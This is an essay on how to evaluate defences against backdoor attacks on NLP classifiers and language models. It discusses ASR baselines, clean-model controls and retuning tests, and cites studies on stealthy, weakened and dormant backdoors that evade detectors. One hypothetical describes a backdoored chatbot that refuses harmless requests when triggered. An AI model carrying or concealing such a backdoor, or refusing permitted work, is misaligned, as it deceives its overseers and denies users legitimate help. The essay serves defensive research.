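In *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) ask whether ordinary users might set off a backdoor by accident. Their false triggered rate is the share of source examples that a backdoored model assigns to the target label when the text contains only part of the trigger.

Suppose the trigger is the sentence "I have watched this movie with my friends at a nearby cinema last weekend". Few people would write exactly that, but many might write "I have watched this movie". If the shorter phrase also sets off the backdoor, users will soon notice strange results. Yang and colleagues designed an attack to avoid this. The stated aim in their published code, lancopku's *SOS*, is that the backdoor should respond only when all the trigger words are present.

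A low false triggered rate helps the attacker, because it makes the backdoor harder to notice. It doesn't show that a defence worked, since a defence could stop a model responding to fragments of the trigger while leaving its response to the full trigger intact.

The false triggered rate also includes mistakes that have nothing to do with a backdoor. A clean BERT model labels about a third of OLID's offensive tweets "not offensive" when they contain BadNets' meaningless tokens, so its rate for one of those tokens alone would probably be similar. A tester needs to run the clean model on the same fragments to see how much the poisoning added to the rate.

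The measure works well when the trigger is a fixed sentence or set of words, but less well for BITE, which adds whichever words from a long list happen to fit. BITE therefore has no complete trigger to compare with a partial one. Its trigger words are also common in ordinary reviews, so if they often set off the backdoor by accident, clean accuracy should already be lower.

### Effect of label-correlated triggers

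The table applies the measures to a perfect repair of two attacks on SST-2, to show which ones a label-correlated trigger distorts. It assumes that each repair restores the clean model's ASR exactly and loses no accuracy. The clean model's ASR is 3.8 per cent with InsertSent's trigger and 41.4 per cent with BITE's rewrites. The BITE figure is probably high in part because of label-correlated words.

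| Measure after a perfect repair | InsertSent | BITE |
|---|---|---|
| ASRD | 0 | 0 |
| Rescaled excess | 0% | 0% |
| Robust accuracy | 96.2% | 58.6% |
| DER | 0.98 | 0.70 |

Robust accuracy and DER make the repair of BITE look much worse than the other, although both repairs are perfect. The false triggered rate has the same weakness, because a single word that already suggests the target label can mislead a clean model. Subtracting the clean model's score removes this distortion from robust accuracy and the false triggered rate. For DER, the tester can compare the defence's score with the score that a perfect repair would get.

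ASRD and rescaled excess give the correct result when a defence removes the backdoor completely, but a label-correlated trigger can still distort them when some of the backdoor remains. It lowers the highest ASRD an attack can reach. It also makes rescaled excess a less reliable measure of the backdoor's strength, because the poisoning may act on the same words that mislead the clean model. The paired counts don't require the poisoning and the misleading words to act independently, but they can't separate the two causes on examples where both models fail.

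## What a defence evaluation needs to report

Excess ASR, paired counts and the other corrections need results from a clean model, and some need its output on every test example. Readers can't reconstruct these results from a paper that gives only ASR and clean accuracy, so researchers have to collect them when they run the experiment.

### What defence papers report now

The broadest survey of current practice, by Abad and colleagues, covers 183 papers on backdoor defences. Nine leading conferences, four on security and five on AI, published all but two of them between 2018 and 2025. The other two describe popular defences from elsewhere. For each paper, Abad and colleagues recorded the datasets, attacks and metrics, and whether the researchers had tested the defence when there was no attack.

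Papers reported an ASR for about 65 per cent of the defences at AI conferences, and a clean accuracy for 48 per cent. At security conferences, the figures were 80 and 39 per cent. At least 41 per cent of the defences at security conferences must therefore have had an ASR but no clean accuracy, so readers couldn't tell whether the defence had repaired the model or broken it.

Most of the papers didn't discuss how the defence affects a model without a backdoor, although more have begun to. Abad and colleagues recommend running every defence on such a model and reporting its clean accuracy. This would reveal general damage, but it could miss a change in the clean-model ASR. Suppose a test set has 500 positive and 500 negative reviews, and a defence makes 30 more mistakes on the positive ones and 30 fewer on the negative ones. Accuracy stays the same, but the ASR for the target "negative" rises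 by 6 points.

The survey's experiments, all on image classifiers, suggest why researchers in that field might overlook this. Abad and colleagues ran 13 defences on models trained on unpoisoned images from the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100. Average ASR was never above 0.8 per cent, because few mistakes fall on any one of 100 labels. Average clean accuracy ranged from 3.6 to 82.4 per cent, so it was the more informative number. In a two-class text task, however, every mistake on a source example counts towards ASR. The survey's percentages may also not describe research on text classifiers well, because its nine conferences don't include ACL or EMNLP, where much of that research appears.

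### Seven ambiguities and how to resolve them

Each item in the table below is there because a score without it has at least two plausible explanations.

| Ambiguity | What to report |
|---|---|
| Is it a backdoor, or would any similar model make these mistakes? | ASR of clean models trained by the same recipe, with several random seeds |
| Is it ordinary error, or an effect of the trigger? | Untriggered error rate on the same source examples |
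| Has part of the backdoor survived, or is this a side effect of the defence? | ASR and clean accuracy of a clean model after the defence |
| Do the trigger words predict the label, or would any editing do this? | ASR with control words that are equally common but not correlated with a label |
| Is the model wrong, or has the text changed its meaning? | Human labels for the triggered examples |
| Did the system classify the input correctly, or reject it? | Share of inputs rejected, with and without the trigger |
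| Is the difference real, or could it be chance? | Intervals on the differences between models |

#### Clean models from the same recipe

In *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024) show why the recipe matters. They took FLAN-T5-small, a small language model that can already follow instructions, and trained it further on two versions of the SST-2 film reviews. In one version, 5 per cent of the positive reviews contained a trigger phrase, and in the other, no reviews were poisoned. They then added the phrase to negative reviews from four datasets and counted how often each model answered "positive".

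| Test reviews | Original model | Further training, no poison | Further training, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 13.6% | 9.9% | 99.2% |
| IMDB | 5.7% | 6.7% | 72.9% |
| Yelp | 3.8% | 3.0% | 85.0% |
| Amazon | 4.6% | 3.7% | 77.5% |

Neither the original model nor the model trained on unpoisoned reviews has this backdoor, but only the second is a proper control, because the poison is the only difference between it and the poisoned model. On SST-2, the two baselines are 3.7 points apart. This gap hardly matters when an attack scores 99.2 per cent, but if a defence brought the ASR down to 12 per cent, the result would fall between the two baselines.

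Every triggered test set needs its own clean-model score. Raghuram and colleagues also tested the poisoned model with just one word of the trigger phrase, and its ASR on SST-2 was 20.9 per cent. They don't give a clean model's score for that word alongside this figure, so it is unclear how much of it comes from the backdoor.

Printing the clean model's score next to the defence's results also helps readers interpret them. Tong and colleagues compare GMS with SEEP, a defence that filters the training data, in a test they describe as using BadNets on SST-2. But for both models tested, the GMS scores are identical to those they report elsewhere for LWS. SEEP left an ASR of 24.3 per cent on RoBERTa-large, which is 20.2 points above the clean model if the attack was BadNets, but only 11.5 points above it if the attack was LWS. Readers could have told which attack was used if the table had included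 a row for the clean model.

Training clean models adds little computation, because all the attacks on a dataset can share them. A study with four datasets, five attacks and three seeds trains 60 backdoored models and needs only 12 clean ones.

#### The defence on a clean model

The best comparison for a defended model is a clean model that has gone through the same defence. For example, both may have lost the same attention heads or absorbed parts of the same second model, so any remaining difference in ASR is more likely to come from the poisoning. Tong and colleagues tested GMS on clean models but measured only accuracy. That would satisfy Abad and colleagues' recommendation, but measuring ASR as well would have shown whether GMS makes a model favour one label.

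Some defences need examples that look poisoned, and a clean training set has none. The tester should still use the defence to select the most suspicious examples, because a developer who doesn't know whether the data is poisoned would do the same.

#### Control words

The earlier proposal for testing BITE was to repeat its edits with control words whose z-score is close to zero. A rare word can't reach a high z-score even if it leans heavily towards one label, so control words chosen by z-score alone would tend to be rarer than the trigger words. A model might react to them because they are unfamiliar. The tester can avoid this by pairing each trigger word with a control word that occurs about as often in the training data, is the same part of speech, and appears with each label in roughly the usual proportions.

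A paraphrasing attack has no trigger words to match, so the closest control is to run the same paraphrasing model with a common sentence structure as its template. If a clean model's ASR is high with the common structure too, the paraphrasing model is probably losing information. If the ASR is high only with the attack's rare structure, the structure itself is causing the misclassifications.

#### Human labels

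Raters should label the original texts as well as the triggered ones, because people disagree with some official labels even before any editing. Different people should label the two versions of each text, so that no rater remembers the original. If raters reject the official label for 8 per cent of the originals and 22 per cent of the triggered versions, the attack accounts for about 14 of those 22 percentage points.

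Labelling everything is practical for a test set like SST-2's. Three raters for each of 444 triggered reviews would make 1,332 short judgements.

#### Rejected inputs and intervals

When a defence can reject inputs, the tester should report what share of triggered examples got the target label, what share got another label, and what share the defence rejected. Readers can then calculate ASR by either of the usual rules.

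The intervals should cover differences between models, because the conclusions depend on them. They also need to reflect variation between training runs. Abad and colleagues repeated one BadNets experiment on CIFAR-100 ten times for each defence. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but ASR varied widely for more than half. They recommend reporting the spread as well as the average.

### An invented example

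The figures in this table are invented. They describe a sentiment classifier with "negative" as the target label, an attack that adds natural words to positive reviews, and a defence that retrains the model and rejects inputs that look unusual. The attack rewrote 1,100 positive reviews. Raters judged 100 of them no longer positive, so the table covers the other 1,000.

| Model (invented figures) | Target label, no trigger | Target label, control words | Target label, trigger | Rejected, trigger | Clean accuracy |
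|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 6% | 12% | 30% | – | 94% |
| Clean, defended | 5% | 10% | 26% | 8% | 91% |
| Backdoored | 6% | 12% | 95% | – | 94% |
| Backdoored, defended | 5% | 11% | 34% | 9% | 91% |

A paper that gave only the standard scores would report that the defence cut ASR from 95 to 34 per cent and lowered accuracy by three points. A third of the attacks still work, so the defence looks mediocre.

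The clean model's ASR is already 30 per cent, which changes that impression. Of those 30 points, 6 are ordinary mistakes. Editing the text with neutral words adds another 6, and the remaining 18 appear only with the attack's own words, presumably because those words suggest a negative review. None of the 30 points comes from reviews that had really become negative, because the raters removed those.

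The repaired model's ASR is 34 per cent. Applying the same defence to the clean model lowers its ASR from 30 to 26 per cent, partly by rejecting some reviews, so the repaired model is 8 points worse than the defended clean model. Subtracting the undefended clean model's 30 per cent instead gives an excess ASR of 4 points, which is half the remaining effect of the poisoning and makes the repair look almost complete.

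Suppose the researchers trained five pairs of models, and the differences between the defended backdoored model and the defended clean one were 5, 7, 8, 9 and 11 points. The average is 8, with a 95 per cent interval of about 5.2 to 10.8, so some effect of the poisoning very probably survives the defence on these reviews. With only three pairs and the same spread between runs, the interval would be about 2.4 to 13.6. Three is the usual number in the papers on text classifiers, which leaves a good deal of uncertainty about differences of this size.

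### Whether to leave out attacks with high clean-model rates

Some researchers would avoid the problem by dropping attacks like BITE. Tong and colleagues leave BITE out of their main comparison and give its results in an appendix, with the clean model's score. Arora and colleagues keep BITE in their main comparison and report the clean model's ASR there too.

There is a statistical case for leaving such attacks out. With RoBERTa-large on SST-2, the scores of the clean and undefended models differ by only 43 points for BITE, compared with 96 for BadNets. The clean model's score also has a larger margin of error for BITE, about 4.5 points against 1.8. That margin is about a tenth of the range in which a defence can improve on BITE, but only a fiftieth for BadNets. A test that noisy ranks defences poorly, and readers who look only at the headline table may mistake a score of 45 per cent for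 a failure.

Leaving BITE out of the main comparison also hides a useful result. LWS and BITE both replace words with natural alternatives, but Z-Defense fails against LWS and mostly works against BITE. It lowers ASR only from 98.0 to 97.3 per cent against LWS on SST-2. Against BITE, ASR falls from 81.0 to 44.9 per cent, which removes about 85 per cent of the excess over the clean model.

It is also hard to decide how high a clean model's score must be before an attack is excluded. Tong and colleagues state no threshold, and they keep LWS and HiddenKiller despite their high clean-model scores on OLID. A clean model's score depends on the dataset as much as on the attack. Dropping BITE altogether, for example, would discard its results on AG News, where a clean model scores close to zero. If researchers choose what to exclude after seeing the results, they may end up dropping the attacks that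 make their own defence look weak.

Whether to keep an attack such as BITE in a comparison of defences should depend on why the clean model scores high on it. If human labels show that most of the clean model's "successes" are correct answers about texts whose meaning has changed, the test set is faulty and the tester should remove those texts. If the clean model is really making mistakes, an attacker could exploit that weakness, so the attack belongs in the comparison with the clean model's score beside it. Nobody has published labels for BITE's full test sets, so keeping it seems the better default. Leaving it out of an average over attacks is easier to justify, because the average doesn't show the clean model's score on BITE, which readers need to interpret the result.

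### When a low score hides a surviving backdoor

A high ASR can make a successful repair look like a failure. Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and treat a low ASR as proof that the backdoor is gone.

A chatbot gives the simplest example of how ASR can be low while the trigger still does harm. Suppose a backdoor makes the chatbot refuse harmless requests with one fixed sentence, and the tester counts only replies that contain that sentence. After a defence, the chatbot gives the fixed sentence to 10 of 100 triggered requests, refuses 60 in other words and answers 30 properly. ASR is 10 per cent, but most triggered requests still fail. If the chatbot answers 75 of the same requests properly without the trigger, it gives only 40 per cent as many proper answers with it. Reporting the share of useful answers with and without the trigger would show this.

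#### Retuning tests

In a classifier, a backdoor can be too weak to change many labels but still be easy to restore. A retuning test checks for this by briefly training the defended model on a small set of examples, some of which pair the trigger with the attacker's label. If ASR rises much faster than it does in a clean model trained on the same examples, the defence probably left part of the backdoor in place.

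Tong and colleagues ran this test on SST-2 with the BadNets trigger, using 0.1 per cent of the original poisoned training set.

| Model | ASR before | ASR after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAG | 84.4% | 98.2% | 13.8 points |
| PURE | 6.3% | 19.4% | 13.1 points |
| GMS | 3.8% | 11.9% | 8.1 points |
| Clean model | 4.1% | 9.5% | 5.4 points |

With just one other model to merge, WAG hardly removed the backdoor, so Tong and colleagues' conclusion that it is easy to bring back doesn't tell us whether a backdoor can remain hidden after a defence appears to remove it. PURE is a better example. Its ASR was only about two points above the clean model's before retuning and about ten points above it afterwards. Tong and colleagues had also helped this version of PURE by giving it the full clean training set, since they otherwise had trouble getting a usable model.

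After retuning, GMS's ASR is 2.4 points above the clean model's, with a margin of error of about 4 points if the two rates came from separate samples, so the test gives no clear sign of a surviving backdoor. Before retuning, GMS seems to make the model favour "positive", which keeps its ASR low. Retuning also includes ordinary reviews, and GMS's clean accuracy rose from 91.9 to 93.8 per cent, so part of the rise in ASR may come from the model becoming less biased towards "positive". The untriggered error rate before and after retuning would help to distinguish this effect from a surviving backdoor.

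Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) made retuning tests prominent with their work on image classifiers, *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*. They applied five repair methods, all of which reduced ASR to very low levels, and then retrained the models for five passes over 1,000 images, including a few with the trigger. ASR rose again quickly in every case, reaching roughly 82 and 85 per cent on average for two of the best methods.

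Clean models given the same retraining kept a low ASR. Backdoored models also kept a low ASR if they had first been repaired by training on images that contain the real trigger but have their correct labels, a method Min and colleagues call exact purification. In one set of experiments on CIFAR-10, the repaired models' average ASR was 1.3 per cent before the retraining and 2.2 per cent after. A defender would need to know the trigger to use this method, but the result shows that a repair can last.

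Min and colleagues reason that a clean model can't learn a backdoor from so few examples, so fast relearning must mean that part of the old one remained. Their results on images support this, but in Tong and colleagues' test, the clean text model's ASR more than doubled. A retuning result for text therefore needs a clean model for comparison, as the original ASR does.

Min and colleagues investigated why most repairs were so fragile by blending the weights of each repaired model with those of the backdoored one. With the usual methods, ASR rose above 20 per cent once the backdoored model made up more than half of the blend. With exact purification, it stayed at or below about 2 per cent until the backdoored model's share passed 80 per cent. They conclude that the usual methods leave the weights too close to those of the backdoored model, and they propose a defence that pushes them further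 away. Models repaired this way withstood retuning much better, though their average ASR on the Tiny-ImageNet dataset still rose from 1.6 to 7.5 per cent.

#### Looking for remains without retraining

An attacker usually can't retrain someone else's model, so Min and colleagues also searched for small changes to triggered images that would restore the attacker's label. Their first search method also fooled clean models, so it was partly finding ordinary adversarial perturbations. They then penalised changes that altered the output of a model repaired by exact purification, which stood in for a clean model. The revised method raised ASR by an average of 66 points in the repaired models but had little effect on clean ones. If they hadn't tested clean models, the first method's results would have looked like good evidence that the backdoors had survived.

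Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, take the parts of an image classifier that respond most to the trigger and compare their activity before and after a defence. The resulting measure is 0 for a clean model and 1 for the undefended backdoored model. It stayed high for several defences that had reduced ASR almost to zero.

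This is less conclusive than it looks. A defended model starts from the backdoored model's weights, so even after a perfect repair it would probably resemble the backdoored model more than a separately trained clean model does. Measuring parts of the model unrelated to the trigger would give a fairer baseline. Zhu and colleagues have stronger evidence from a further experiment, where slightly altered triggers made the defended models output the attacker's label again.

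#### Backdoors with a low ASR by design

An attacker can also aim for a low ASR from the start. Riaz and Yu weakened the backdoors in image classifiers and ran four detectors on them. The detectors caught the ordinary backdoored models but missed the weakened ones. One detector, DeBackdoor, searches for a trigger and scores how well it works on a scale from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10, the score was 0.91 for an ordinary backdoored model, 0.16 for a weakened one and 0.11 for a clean one.

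The weakened backdoors could still be useful to an attacker. Riaz and Yu searched for small changes that would get triggered images classified as the target label, and the search took fewer steps on the weakened models than on clean ones. They conclude that the attacker can set a backdoor's ASR.

Riaz and Yu weaken a backdoor by training the model on triggered images with correct labels, which is also how exact purification works. The main difference is that Riaz and Yu stop training once ASR falls into a chosen low range, whereas Min and colleagues use the procedure to remove the backdoor as fully as possible. So similar training can hide a backdoor or remove it, and a low ASR may not show which has happened. Running the retuning test on Riaz and Yu's models would be a good way to find out how different the two outcomes are.

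A detector can miss a backdoor even when ASR is high, so a negative result doesn't prove that a model is clean. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) first ran three detectors on a standard set of 140 sentiment classifiers. The detectors correctly identified 69 to 81 per cent of the backdoored models and 83 to 100 per cent of the clean ones. The separate score for clean models matters because a detector that flagged every model would catch all the backdoored ones. The researchers then trained new backdoored models either more or less intensively than usual. Each change made the backdoors harder to detect in 12 of 18 comparisons, and in one case a detector's success rate fell from 100 per cent to zero.

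The timing of a test can also matter. *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors* (2024) describes backdoors that stay dormant when the model is first deployed, even if the trigger is present, and become active later without further action by the attacker. A single ASR measurement before deployment would not detect such a backdoor. Testers could measure ASR again after the kinds of changes the model will go through in use, such as further training on clean data, and compare the result with that of a clean model put through the same changes.
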